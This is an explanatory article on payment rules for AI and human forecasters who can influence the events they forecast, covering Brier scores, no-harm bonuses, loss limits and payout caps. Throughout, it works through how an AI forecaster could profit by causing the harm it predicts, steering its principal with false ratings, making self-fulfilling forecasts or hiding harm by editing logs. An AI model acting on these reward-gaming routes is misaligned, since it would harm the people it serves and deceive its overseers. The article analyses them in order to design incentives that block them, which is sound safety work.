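# Paying AI forecasters so that they gain from preventing harm and never from causing it

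## How forecasters are scored, and what changes when they can act

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a dam fails within the year. A buyer can pay for such forecasts by results, using what statisticians call a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment based on the forecast and the outcome. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field's theory and practice, traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on weather forecasts. Businesses and others have used scoring rules since.

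Some forecasters, unlike weather forecasters, can influence the events they forecast. An engineer who estimates the chance of a dam failure may also control the sluice gates, and an AI system that predicts outages in a computer network may have permission to change the network's settings. An acting forecaster is a person or AI system that both forecasts an event and can change its probability. It can earn more from an accuracy payment either by learning more about the event or by making the event easier to predict. If the event is harmful, the easiest way to make it predictable may be to cause it.

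This is a problem for the principal, meaning whoever asks for the forecast, pays for it and cares about the outcome. Researchers have proposed a family of payment rules, many of them deliberately lopsided, under which the forecaster would gain by preventing the harm and never by causing it. For an AI system, the "payment" is usually a number that developers use in training, not money, but the mathematics is the same. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that reversing the sign of the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard one, gives the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models.

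### Paying for honest probabilities

A forecaster who believes the probability of harm is q reports a probability p. The outcome y is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule sets the forecaster's payment, S(p, y). The rule is proper if reporting p = q gives the forecaster the highest expected payment, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

Many sensible-looking formulas fail this test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute score, 1 − |p − y|, as an example. A forecaster who believes the harm has a 30% chance of happening and reports p expects a score of 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is largest at p = 0, so the forecaster expects 0.70 for falsely reporting that the harm cannot happen, compared with 0.58 for honestly reporting 30%.

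Squaring the error repairs this. The Brier reward, 1 − (p − y)², pays 1 − (1 − p)² if the harm occurs and 1 − p² if it does not. A forecaster with belief q therefore expects

1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The report q affects the expected score only through the term (p − q)², which is zero when q equals the forecaster's belief p and lowers the score otherwise. At a belief of 30%, the honest report has an expected score of 0.79, a report of 50% has 0.75, and a report of 0%, which did so well under the absolute score, has 0.70. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) presents the same rule as a penalty to minimise; subtracting the penalty from 1 doesn't change which report is best.

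The other term, q(1 − q), is the variance of the event, which measures how unpredictable it is. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the same split between the error in the report and the difficulty of the event itself. No report, however honest, can reduce the second part, so a meteorologist has to accept it.

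Calibration is a different standard from the score, though people often confuse the two. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and earns 0.79 a day on average. A better-informed colleague says 10% on three quarters of the days and 90% on the rest. If those probabilities match the frequencies, the colleague is just as well calibrated but earns 0.91. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* notes that proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness, which is how close the forecasts are to 0 or 1.

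The colleague scores the extra 0.12 by knowing more about the weather. But you can't tell from a good record where the sharpness came from. A forecaster that says 95% and then makes the event happen 95% of the time is also calibrated and very sharp.

### The assumption that the forecaster only watches

The theory excludes this possibility. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy did so explicitly in a paper on paying for forecasts. One of its numbered assumptions, as quoted by Boeken and colleagues, is that neither the forecaster nor the principal "can influence the predicted event". Brier had made the same assumption without stating it, according to *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019). He had little need to state it, because he was scoring forecasts of the next day's weather, which forecasters can't influence.

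McCarthy later partly addressed the excluded case. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the original set-up, in which someone pays a weatherman and must first get him to state his actual probabilities. He then considered a contractor whose actions fully determine how a business turns out. He conjectured that the only way to motivate such a contractor fully is to sell him the business, and that a contractor who cannot afford it will be only partly motivated, whatever the contract. McCarthy offered no theorem and said he did not intend to work on one.

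### The best payment available at each level of risk

To see what an acting forecaster would do, forget the report for a moment and ask how much each level of risk is worth to it. Let G(q) be the highest expected payment a forecaster can obtain when the probability of harm is q. Under the Brier reward the best report is the honest one, the error term disappears, and

G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q).

The curve is lowest, at 0.75, when the harm has a 50% chance of happening, and rises to 1 at both ends, where the harm is certain or impossible.

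G is convex, or bowl-shaped, for every payment rule, whether or not the rule involves squaring. This means that between any two of its points, the curve never rises above the straight line joining them. The tutorial *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows why with a small example. Someone crossing a university campus can walk or take a ride. The ride is worth 4 in any weather. Walking is worth 10 if it is clear and 2 if it snows, so at a probability of snow q it is worth 10 − 8q on average. Plotted against q, the value of the ride is a flat line and the value of walking is a falling one. The traveller takes whichever is higher, walking up to a 75% chance of snow and riding beyond it. The value of the best choice therefore follows the falling line and then the flat one, bending upward where they meet. Taking the highest of any set of straight lines always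 produces a convex curve.

A forecaster choosing a report is in the same position as the traveller. For any fixed report p, the expected payment is q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0), which is a straight line in q. The forecaster picks the report whose line is highest at its belief q, so G is the upper edge of all these lines and is therefore convex. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) uses this argument for truthful payment schemes in general, including auctions as well as forecasts. The argument also holds when the forecaster does not report honestly. Under the absolute score, the forecaster reports 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to its belief, and G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is V-shaped and convex.

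Convexity also explains why forecasters investigate. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% belief, and research will move it to 10% three times in four and to 90% otherwise. The research raises expected pay from 0.79 to 0.91, as it did for the better-informed colleague in the rainy town. If a designer straightened the curve to stop forecasters from profiting by making an outcome more certain, they would also lose the pay for learning more about it.

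### A forecaster with three options

Suppose a system forecasts a harm that has a 30% probability if nobody interferes. The system can leave the probability there, cut it to 10%, or raise it to 95%, and none of these takes any effort or resources. It knows its options before it reports. Once it has chosen one, honest reporting maximizes its expected Brier reward, so it will report honestly.

| What the system does | Probability of harm, and report | Pay if harm occurs | Pay if no harm occurs | Expected pay, G(q) |
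|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the risk alone | 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Cuts the risk | 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Raises the risk | 95% | 0.9975 | 0.0975 | 0.9525 |

Accuracy pay alone favours causing the harm. It requires no malice and no false report: the system announces 95%, and 95% is correct.

The expected reward for prevention is 0.12 higher than for doing nothing, so a system that could only lower the risk would lower it. Raising the risk to 95% has a slightly higher expected reward than prevention only because 95% is closer to certainty than 10% is. If the system could raise the risk only to 85%, its expected reward for doing so would be 0.8725 and it would choose prevention. The expected Brier reward is the same at 5% and 95%, so the system's choice depends on whether it can get closer to certainty by preventing the harm or by causing it.

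The cost of acting matters for the same reason. If raising the risk cost the system more than 0.0425 and prevention stayed free, the system would gain more from prevention. On a contract worth up to $1 million, that threshold is $42,500. For a human employee, fear of dismissal or prosecution could easily outweigh that sum. Di and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of two employees who work on a project while also trading on whether it will succeed. When hard work carries its own penalty or reward, within a suitable range, both work as they would with no market and report truthfully. When it carries neither, they may slack off and misreport. An AI system that already holds the relevant permissions may face no comparable deterrent, so the cautious assumption is that raising the risk costs it nothing.

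Convexity means that expected pay is highest at one end of the range of probabilities, but it can be either end, so a payment rule need not push toward harm. If a forecaster is paid whatever the campus traveller gets, with snow as the harm, its expected pay is 9.2 at a 10% risk, 7.6 at 30% and 4 at 95%. Such a forecaster has good reason to prevent the snow. The principal gives up precision, because every report below 75% leads to the same walk and earns the same money, so the forecaster has no reason to say 30% rather than 60%. A fixed bonus whenever the harm does not occur also tilts the curve in favour of lower risk, without changing its curvature.

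### Once the report is fixed

So far the system has planned its report and its action together. A forecaster may also file a report first and only later discover that it can do something about the event. Its report then no longer responds to what it does, and G is the wrong thing to compare. What counts is the difference between the payments in the two outcomes, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), which is the forecaster's gain from harm. For the Brier reward it comes to

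[1 − (1 − p)²] − [1 − p²] = 2p − 1.

The forecaster's gain from the harm occurring is negative for any report under 50% and positive for any report above it. With a report of 30%, the forecaster gets 0.51 if the harm occurs and 0.91 if it does not, a loss of 0.40 from the harm. Given the same three options, this forecaster cuts the risk, because that lifts its expected pay from 0.79 to 0.87, while raising the risk to 95% would lower it to 0.53.

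The two tests give opposite results for the same system at the same starting point. The system causes the harm if it knows its powers in advance, but prevents the harm if it discovers them only after reporting honestly. A principal who ran only the second test, at today's forecast of 30%, would conclude that the payment was safe, which is false for any forecaster that can plan.

The gain from harm is also the slope of G at the reported probability. Wang and Yu give the general form, S(p, y) = G(p) + G′(p)(y − p), where G′ is the slope. Substituting y = 1 and y = 0 and subtracting leaves G′(p). For the Brier reward, the slope of 1 − q(1 − q) is 2q − 1, which matches the gain from harm under that reward. Filing a report commits the forecaster to the line that touches the curve at p. After that, changing the probability of harm only moves it along that line, so it gains by raising the probability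 if the slope is positive and by lowering it if the slope is negative.

A forecaster that has planned the harm is committed in this way. Once it has reported 95%, its gain from harm is 0.90, so it still gains by carrying out the plan. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) proved a general version of this in *Predicting Own Action*. They studied workers who predict their own behaviour, such as whether they will photograph a given place by day or by night, and who learn about the weather before they act. If the payment is a strictly proper scoring rule, a worker who makes her best declaration and then maximises her own payoff will always act with the frequencies she declared. If the rule is not strictly proper, this fails for some workers.

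In their running example, a worker values day and night work equally when it is cloudy, at 5 each. She plans to work by day if it is sunny (a 70% chance), by night if it rains (10%), and to flip a coin if it is cloudy (20%), so she declares an 80% chance of daytime work. Given that declaration, she would receive 4.85 for working by day and 1.21 for working by night, which makes daytime work on a cloudy day worth 9.85 to her and night work 6.21. She therefore works by day whenever it is cloudy, and her actual frequency of daytime work is 90%. Declaring 90% would have paid her slightly more, and she would have kept to it. Oka and colleagues want declarations that workers will keep to, because the company that wants the photographs can plan around them. They accept that some workers will act against their own preferences, and show that the loss cannot exceed the largest possible reward. If the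 forecast concerns a harm instead of a photograph, the same theorem describes a forecaster that makes its own warning come true.

### Acting, steering and publishing

Forecasters can influence events by quite different means, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

The system in the running example acts on the world directly. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied this case in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, where experts forecast an event and can then change its odds. For example, a worker who has predicted that a project will finish late can then delay it. A similar fear, that traders might profit from attacks they had planned, was one reason the Policy Analysis Market, a proposed US government prediction market, was cancelled.

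An adviser who cannot affect the event directly may still influence the principal's decision. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which a principal has two courses of action, one with a 50% chance of success and one with 25%, and takes whichever the adviser rates higher. If the adviser forecasts honestly, the principal takes the better course, and the adviser's expected Brier reward is 0.75, because an even chance is the hardest to score well on. If the adviser instead rates the better course at 20% and the other at its true 25%, the principal takes the other, which halves the chance of success but raises the adviser's expected reward to about 0.81. Nobody can check the false forecast against results, because the principal never tries the course it describes.

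Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, because people other than those paying for it may react to it. A forecast is called performative when its publication changes the probability of the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of an inflation forecast. People who read that prices will soar buy early, and their buying pushes prices up. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that estimates the chance of a bank run, with readers who decide whether to withdraw their savings after seeing the figure. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct once published. Because G is convex, a forecaster choosing among correct forecasts always does best with the lowest or the highest. The Brier reward pays 0.91 at both 10% and 90%, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a bank run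 unlikely to the one that makes it likely. A well-known short story about a fictional machine, the Predict-O-Matic, builds on the same possibility.

Steering and publishing are not always easy to tell apart. A forecast of rising Covid-19 infections may lead a government to impose social distancing, and whether that counts as steering or publishing depends on whether the government commissioned the forecast or read it in the news. Direct action is easier to distinguish from the other two. A principal can prevent both steering and public reaction by sealing the forecast until after the event, but then the forecast can't inform any decision. Sealing does not stop a forecaster that can influence the event directly, because its payment depends on the report and the outcome, not on whether anyone reads the report before the event.

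## An accuracy score with a bonus when no harm occurs

Sealing a forecast does not stop a forecaster that can act on the event directly, so the principal has to change what it pays for. The simplest change is to keep the Brier reward and add a fixed sum B, the no-harm bonus, whenever the harm does not occur. The forecaster gets the same bonus whatever it reported.

The theory behind this comes from Shi and colleagues, who call a payment rule principal-aligned if it gives the forecaster no reason to harm the principal. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes that the forecasters in Shi and colleagues' model act only after they report and care only about the payment. The principal's utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the principal.

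### What the payment must never do

Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned. With a single harm, a proper rule is principal-aligned exactly when G(q), the highest expected payment when the probability of harm is q, never rises with q. A forecaster choosing between two levels of risk then never expects to earn more at the higher one. If G did rise anywhere, some forecaster could profit by moving the risk from the bottom of the rising stretch to the top.

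The same condition covers a forecaster that has already filed its report. Its gain from harm is the slope of G at the reported probability, so it can't gain from harm if that slope is never positive. Under the plain Brier reward, at a report of 30%, whether the forecaster gained from harm depended on whether it planned ahead or acted after reporting. That difference can't arise if the principal requires a slope of zero or less at every probability.

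The plain Brier reward fails because its G rises once the harm is more likely than not. G always bends upwards, but a curve that bends upwards can still fall all the way from q = 0 to q = 1.

### The smallest safe bonus

At a probability of harm q, the forecaster collects the bonus with probability 1 − q. This adds B(1 − q) to its expected pay, so

G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q) + B(1 − q), with slope 2q − 1 − B.

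The slope is greatest at q = 1, where it equals 1 − B. To keep the slope from ever being positive, B must be at least 1, the full range of the Brier reward. If a contract pays up to $1 million for accuracy, the bonus must be at least another $1 million.

The table shows how this affects the system that can leave a risk at 30%, cut it to 10% or raise it to 95%. The last row adds a new option.

| Probability of harm | No bonus | B = 0.06 | B = 1 |
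|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.832 | 1.49 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.964 | 1.81 |
| 95% | 0.9525 | 0.9555 | 1.0025 |
| 99% | 0.9901 | 0.9907 | 1.0001 |

With B = 1, the system earns most by cutting the risk and least by raising it, though any bonus above 0.05 would have been enough to make it choose prevention. Without a bonus, a 95% risk pays 0.0425 more than a 10% risk. The system is 85 percentage points less likely to collect the bonus at 95%, so the two options pay the same when B = 0.0425/0.85 = 0.05. But a principal who set B = 0.06 to save money would be relying on the system's options staying the same. If the system discovers that it can push the risk to 99%, causing the harm pays best again.

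For any two levels of risk a and b, with a the lower, the forecaster prefers a if the bonus B is greater than a + b − 1. If it can choose between no risk and certain harm, any positive bonus is enough, because it can predict either outcome perfectly and only the bonus makes one choice better than the other. The bonus must be large when the forecaster can do little to prevent the harm but has some power to make it certain. If the risk is already 95% and the only alternative is 100%, the bonus has to exceed 0.95.

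Shi and colleagues extend their theory to forecasters whose actions are restricted, which can reduce the bonus needed. If the principal knows that the forecaster can't push the risk above 50%, for example, then a + b − 1 is negative and no bonus is needed. But omitting or shrinking the bonus is safe only if the principal knows what the forecaster can do, and that is hard to be sure of with a capable AI system that has wide permissions. A small bonus also fails if the forecaster discovers a way to reduce the risk only after making its report. Suppose the risk is 95%, the system reports 95%, and it then finds a way to cut the risk to 10%. With B = 0.06 its gain from harm is still 0.84, so it would leave the risk alone, whereas with B = 1 it would cut the risk.

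Some scoring rules can't be repaired with a fixed bonus. The logarithmic rule pays ln p if the harm occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not, so the forecaster gains ln(p/(1 − p)) from harm. This gain is about 4.6 at a report of 99% and about 9.2 at 99.99%, and it grows without limit as the report approaches certainty. To use this rule, the principal would have to refuse reports above some level, such as 99%, and pay a bonus of at least 4.6.

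### Honest reports, and what they cost

The bonus has no effect on what a risk-neutral forecaster reports, meaning one that cares only about its average pay. Its expected payment from reporting p while believing q is

1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) + B(1 − q).

The report still appears only in (p − q)², so the honest report is still the best one, and a forecaster who was calibrated without the bonus will be calibrated with it. (This assumes that the report itself does not move the risk. If a public warning makes people take precautions, the bonus gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate.)

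The bonus also leaves the reward for research unchanged. The research that added 0.12 to expected pay under the plain Brier reward still adds exactly 0.12, because on average research doesn't change how often the forecaster collects the bonus.

In an erratum to their paper, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) measure how strongly a rule rewards real forecasting. A rule provides incentive c if no constant "dummy" report can guarantee the forecaster an expected payment within c of the best available. Under the Brier reward, the safest dummy report is 50%, which loses the forecaster at most 0.25, when the harm is certain or impossible, so the incentive is 0.25. The bonus that aligns a single forecaster leaves this incentive unchanged but doubles the most the principal may have to pay, from 1 to 2. A principal who can't pay more than 1 has to halve every payment, which reduces the incentive to 0.125.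 With n forecasters, the worst-case overpayment grows in proportion to n.

If the forecaster can afford to lose money, the principal can make the contract cheaper by charging a fee of 1 in advance. The forecaster pays the fee in every case, so it changes none of the comparisons. After the fee, the forecaster gains 1 − p² if no harm occurs and loses (1 − p)² if it does, so it can profit only when no harm occurs. With the $1 million contract and a report of 30%, the forecaster gains $910,000 without harm and loses $490,000 with it.

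The forecaster's expected profit simplifies to (1 − q)², which is never negative, so a risk-neutral forecaster would accept these terms at any level of risk. At 30% the expected profit is 0.49, less than the 0.79 the principal would have paid for accuracy alone. But the forecaster may lose as much as the full stake, which many forecasters can't pay. Limiting their losses changes the incentives again.

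### Where the bonus is weak

The curve (1 − q)² is steep when the risk is low and nearly flat when the risk is high. Cutting a risk from 30% to 20% raises the forecaster's expected pay by 0.15, while cutting it from 95% to 85% raises it by only 0.02. If each cut took effort equivalent to 0.05 in pay, the forecaster would make the first and skip the second, though both prevent the same amount of expected harm. A bonus of B = 1 is just enough to keep the forecaster from gaining by causing harm, but it may not be enough to make prevention worth the effort. Raising the bonus by another 1 adds 0.10 to the gain from a ten-point cut, at any level of risk.

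The bonus also gives the forecaster more reason to hide a harm. After reporting a 30% chance of an outage, a forecaster who keeps the outage out of the records gains 0.40 under the plain Brier reward and 1.40 with the full bonus. So whoever decides whether the harm occurred should not rely on logs the forecaster can edit.

A less obvious gap is that a system can gain from an action that makes harm both more likely and easier to predict. Suppose a system has not yet reported and can run a stress test on some equipment. The test raises the chance of failure from 30% to 40%, but the system learns from it in advance whether the equipment will fail. It can then report 0% or 100% and always be right. With B = 1, its expected pay is 1 + 0.6 = 1.60 if it runs the test, compared with 1.49 if it leaves the equipment alone. The system therefore gains from a test that makes harm more likely, even though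 G decreases over the whole range of probabilities.

This happens because the system gains 0.21 from its foreknowledge and loses only 0.10 in expected bonus from the extra ten percentage points of risk. A bonus above 2.1 would stop this test. But if the test raised the risk by only one point, the bonus would have to exceed 21, so no fixed bonus stops every test of this kind. The order of events in Shi and colleagues' model does stop them, because the system commits to its forecast of 30% first. What it learns later then earns it nothing, and the test lowers its expected pay by 0.14. The principal should therefore collect the forecast before the system starts interfering, and not pay for later revisions. This is a serious restriction for a system that is supposed to update its forecasts all day.

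### Forecasters who dislike risk

The argument for honest reporting fails for someone who is risk-averse, such as a person who would rather have a sure $400,000 than an even chance of $1 million. In a standard model of risk aversion, satisfaction grows with the square root of pay, so four times the money gives twice the satisfaction. A forecaster who fits this model and believes the harm has a 30% chance reports about 35% under the plain Brier reward and about 42% with the full bonus.

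The higher report works like insurance. With the bonus, an honest report of 30% pays 1.91 if there is no harm and 0.51 if there is. A report of 42% pays about 1.82 and 0.66. The forecaster accepts about 0.014 less pay on average to make its pay less dependent on whether harm occurs. The bonus makes this overreporting worse because it widens the gap in pay between the two outcomes.

Risk aversion leads the forecaster to overstate the probability of harm, but doesn't make it want harm. With B = 1, it receives at least 1 if there is no harm and at most 1 if there is, whatever it reports, so anyone who prefers more money to less will still want no harm to occur. A principal who mainly wants prevention might therefore tolerate inflated forecasts. One who uses the forecast to decide whether to evacuate a town probably can't, and can't simply correct for the exaggeration, because its size depends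 on the forecaster's wealth and attitude to risk.

The usual remedy is to pay in lottery tickets. The principal fixes a single prize, and the score determines the chance of winning it. Payments under the full bonus run from 0 to 2, so dividing them by 2 turns them into probabilities. In a draw with 10,000 tickets, a forecaster who reported 30% would hold 9,550 of them if no harm occurred and 2,550 if it did. The forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, so it can't choose a safer, middling payment and does best by maximising its chance of winning. That chance is half the old expected payment, so honest reporting is again best. With a belief of 30%, reporting honestly gives a 74.5% chance of the prize, and reporting 42% gives about 73.8%. In the running example, the chance is 90.5% if the forecaster cuts the risk to 10% and about 50% if it raises the risk to 95%.

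This depends on the forecaster treating probabilities consistently, which people often don't do. A rise in its chance of winning from 10% to 20% must be worth as much to it as a rise from 80% to 90%. The prize must also be worth as much after the harm as without it. If the harm is a flood that leaves the forecaster needing cash, so that the prize is worth twice as much to it afterwards, it will report about 46% when it believes the probability is 30%. If harm is likely enough, such a forecaster could even gain from the flood, counting only the lottery.

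### Forecasters with something else at stake

The minimum bonus also assumes that the forecaster has no other income that depends on the event. A maintenance contractor who forecasts breakdowns may also get paid to repair them. If a breakdown brings in repair work worth 0.3, the slope of the contractor's total income is 2q − 1 − B + 0.3, and the bonus has to be at least 1.3. The principal has to know about the repair work to set the bonus correctly.

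Boutilier studies a related problem, in which the expert cares about the decision that follows the forecast. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain looks too likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall that would host it instead. Suppose the mayor moves the ceremony indoors when the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, and the forecaster then gets a kickback worth 0.1. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% loses only 0.01 of expected Brier reward by reporting just over 40%, so the kickback gives the forecaster a reason to lie.

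Boutilier's solution is a payment that, added to the expert's private interest, forms a proper scoring rule. Here the mayor could pay an extra 0.1 whenever she uses the park, which cancels the kickback. She doesn't have to know the kickback's exact size, because Boutilier proves limits on how far an expert will misreport when the principal knows the expert's interests only roughly. The limits are tighter when G is more strongly curved. Under the Brier reward, misreporting by ten percentage points costs the forecaster 0.01, so if the mayor's estimate of the kickback is wrong by 0.01, the report can't be off by more than ten points.

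### More than one possible harm

The principal only has to know that a harm is bad when there is just one, but when harms come in different sizes, it has to say how bad each one is. For example, a network outage might last either one hour or ten, and the principal might consider the long outage ten times as bad. If, for a given report, the forecaster receives 1 when there is no outage and 0 after a long one, it has to receive exactly 0.9 after a short one.

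If the payment for a short outage were 0.8, a system facing a certain short outage would gain by exchanging it for an 11% chance of a long one. Its expected pay would rise from 0.8 to 0.89, and the principal's expected loss from 1 to 1.1. If the payment were 0.95, a system facing a 9% chance of a long outage would gain by exchanging it for a certain short one. Its expected pay would rise from 0.91 to 0.95, and the principal's expected loss from 0.9 to 1. Only a payment that rises linearly with the principal's utility removes both incentives.

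*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) proves a similar result for an expert who recommends an action and predicts what it will lead to. The payment must be a straight-line function of the principal's utility and must never slope downwards. The principal can therefore strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected utility, but not about any other feature of its possible outcomes. In the outage example, a short outage that is certain and a 10% chance of a long one have the same expected loss, so the forecaster has no reason to say which it expects, even though an engineer deciding whether to order backup generators would want to know.

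Shi and colleagues also consider a principal who is uncertain about its own utility, and find a richer characterisation. As a possible illustration, suppose the principal is unsure whether the long outage is five or twenty times as bad as the short one, and insists only on ruling out actions that are worse on both valuations. The payment after a short outage can then lie anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95 and can vary with the report, so the principal can reward accurate forecasts of how long an outage will last. However, the principal also accepts some actions that may turn out badly. With a payment of 0.9, a system would prefer a 9% chance of a long outage to a certain short one, which is the worse choice if the long outage is twenty times as bad.

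A symmetric scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal never has to state its preferences. This is convenient for a company that can't agree on what an hour of lost service is worth. But the plain Brier reward is symmetric, and under it a forecaster can earn more by causing a harm than by preventing it.

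## Loss limits and payout caps

A forecaster who has paid a $1 million fee for the Brier reward with a full no-harm bonus can lose up to $1 million if the harm occurs. Few people could cover that loss, and an AI system usually has no assets for a principal to seize. Many contracts therefore include a loss limit, a floor below which the forecaster's payment cannot fall. Economists call the strictest version limited liability. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) defines it as a guarantee that the agent never has to pay the principal. Without such a limit, the principal could sell the business to whoever runs it, as McCarthy conjectured. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) dismisses this as unrealistic because salespeople don't usually buy the companies they work for.

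Kadan and Swinkels (2004), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, give examples of both floors and ceilings on pay. Minimum wages and personal wealth set floors. A firm can't pay a manager more than the firm is worth, and for much of the 1980s Swedish labour law set a band of permitted pay for each profession. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, cap every payment because a limit on the average alone would allow enormous payments in unlikely outcomes. For a forecaster that can influence the outcome, a cap also limits what it can earn if the harm occurs, and so what it could gain by causing the harm.

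### A fixed payment draws out no forecast

The simplest one-sided contract pays a fixed sum c if the harm occurs, whatever the forecaster reported, and pays according to the report only if it does not. With c set at zero, nobody can profit from harm and nobody can end up owing money. But the principal learns nothing. Write f(p) for the payment when no harm follows a report of p. A forecaster with belief q expects

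qc + (1 − q)f(p).

The report affects only f(p), and the factor 1 − q in front of it is positive unless the forecaster is certain of harm. The best report is therefore the one that makes f(p) largest, whatever the forecaster believes. If f(p) = 1 − p², everyone reports 0, including someone who thinks the harm has a 99% chance of happening.

The no-harm bonus avoids this problem because the principal adds it to a score that still depends on the report, whether or not harm occurs. Honest forecasting requires that a report that earns more if no harm occurs earn less if harm does occur. *Buying Opinions* (2022) makes the related point that an agent will investigate and report honestly only if it bears some risk.

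The fixed contract still works very well as a payment for prevention. With c = 0 and f(0) = 1, the system in the running example has an expected payment of 0.70 if it leaves the risk at 30%, 0.90 if it cuts the risk to 10%, and 0.05 if it raises the risk to 95%. A principal who only wants prevention may need nothing more. Papireddygari and Waggoner note that a single contract is as good as a menu of contracts when the agent has to take an action but has no information to gather.

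### Limiting what the forecaster can lose

Take the rule that pays 1 − p² without harm and −(1 − p)² with it, which is the full bonus rule after the fee. Now limit the loss to L. The limit applies wherever (1 − p)² is greater than L, which means to reports below 1 − √L. All of those reports now cost the forecaster the same L if the harm occurs, and the lowest one earns the most if it doesn't. A forecaster choosing among them reports 0 and expects 1 − q − qL. An honest report that the limit doesn't touch earns (1 − q)², so honesty pays better when

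(1 − q)² > 1 − q − qL,

which simplifies to q > 1 − L. (If the belief itself is below 1 − √L, the reports outside the limit earn even less than (1 − q)², so 0 is still best.)

On the $1 million contract, a loss limit of $250,000 means L = 0.25, and everyone who puts the probability of harm below 75% reports 0. The limit only changes the payments for reports below 50%, but it reduces the possible loss from reporting 0 so much that some forecasters with higher estimates also switch to 0. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% expects $250,000 from reporting 0 and $160,000 from reporting 60%.

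The forecaster still has an incentive to prevent harm. In the running example, its expected pay rises from 0.0025 at a 95% risk to 0.625 at 30% and 0.875 at 10%, so it cuts the risk. For middling risks, the limit even increases the reward for prevention. Reducing a risk from 70% to 60% adds 0.125 to expected pay, compared with 0.07 without the limit. But the principal loses the warning. Suppose a dam has a 70% chance of failing and the forecaster can do nothing about it. The forecaster reports 0, and an owner who believes the report won't evacuate the valley. An owner who understands the contract learns only that the risk is below 75%.

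A forecaster's losses can be limited even if the contract sets no limit. A forecaster with $250,000 and no credit can lose at most $250,000, and the principal may not know this. Requiring the whole stake as a deposit solves the problem, but it excludes forecasters without the money unless someone else funds them, as the sponsor of a prediction market might.

The principal has better ways to limit losses to 0.25. It could refuse all reports below 50%, which would make forecasts honest from 50% upwards instead of from 75%. It could also divide every payment by four. All forecasts would stay honest, but the reward for cutting a risk from 30% to 10% would fall from 0.32 to 0.08, compared with 0.25 under the loss limit. Or it could keep the original rule and add a guaranteed payment of 0.75, which keeps forecasts honest and incentives unchanged but costs $750,000 on the $1 million contract.

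Loss limits also benefit people who know nothing. Fund managers commonly take 20% of any returns above a benchmark and pay nothing back when they fall short. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) shows that unskilled managers can game any fee structure that doesn't penalize underperformance, earning fees at least as high, per dollar of expected returns, as those of the most skilled. According to *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), postponing bonuses or clawing them back doesn't prevent this.

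Forecasters of rare harms can exploit the loss limit in a similar way. Suppose a harm has a 5% chance of occurring each year. With the limit, a forecaster who knows only that rate reports 0 every year and earns 0.9375 on average. An expert who always knows in advance whether the harm will occur earns 0.95. The limit therefore reduces the expert's advantage from 0.0475 to 0.0125.

When harms come in different sizes, a floor can also encourage gambling. Kadan and Swinkels show that if a floor rules out the contract the principal would otherwise use to get a given level of effort, the cheapest remaining contract pays the minimum for a range of poor outcomes. Within that range, the agent's pay doesn't fall as the outcome gets worse. In the earlier example, a network outage might last one hour or ten, and the system is paid 1 for no outage, 0.9 for a short one and 0 for a long one. If the principal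 adds a floor of 0.5, a system facing a certain short outage gains by exchanging it for a 15% chance of a long one and otherwise no outage. Its expected pay rises from 0.9 to 0.925, while the principal's expected loss rises from 1 to 1.5.

### Capping what the forecaster earns from harm

Under the plain Brier reward, the payment after harm rises from 0 for a report of 0% to 1 for a report of 100%. Suppose the principal caps this payment at 0.75, the amount that a report of 50% earns. Every report above 50% then earns 0.75 if the harm occurs, and the higher the report, the less it earns if the harm doesn't occur. So nobody reports more than 50%. A forecaster who believes the probability of harm is 50% or lower still reports honestly, but one with a higher belief reports 50% and earns 0.75 whether or not the harm occurs.

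In the running example, expected pay is 0.79 at a 30% risk, 0.91 at 10% and 0.75 at 95%, so the system cuts the risk. No forecaster can gain by raising a risk. The principal gets this result without offering a bonus and never pays more than 1, half the maximum under the full bonus rule.

A payout cap distorts forecasts less than a loss limit does because it only makes some reports less attractive. A loss limit makes some reports more attractive, which draws forecasters away from honest reports whose payoffs the limit doesn't change.

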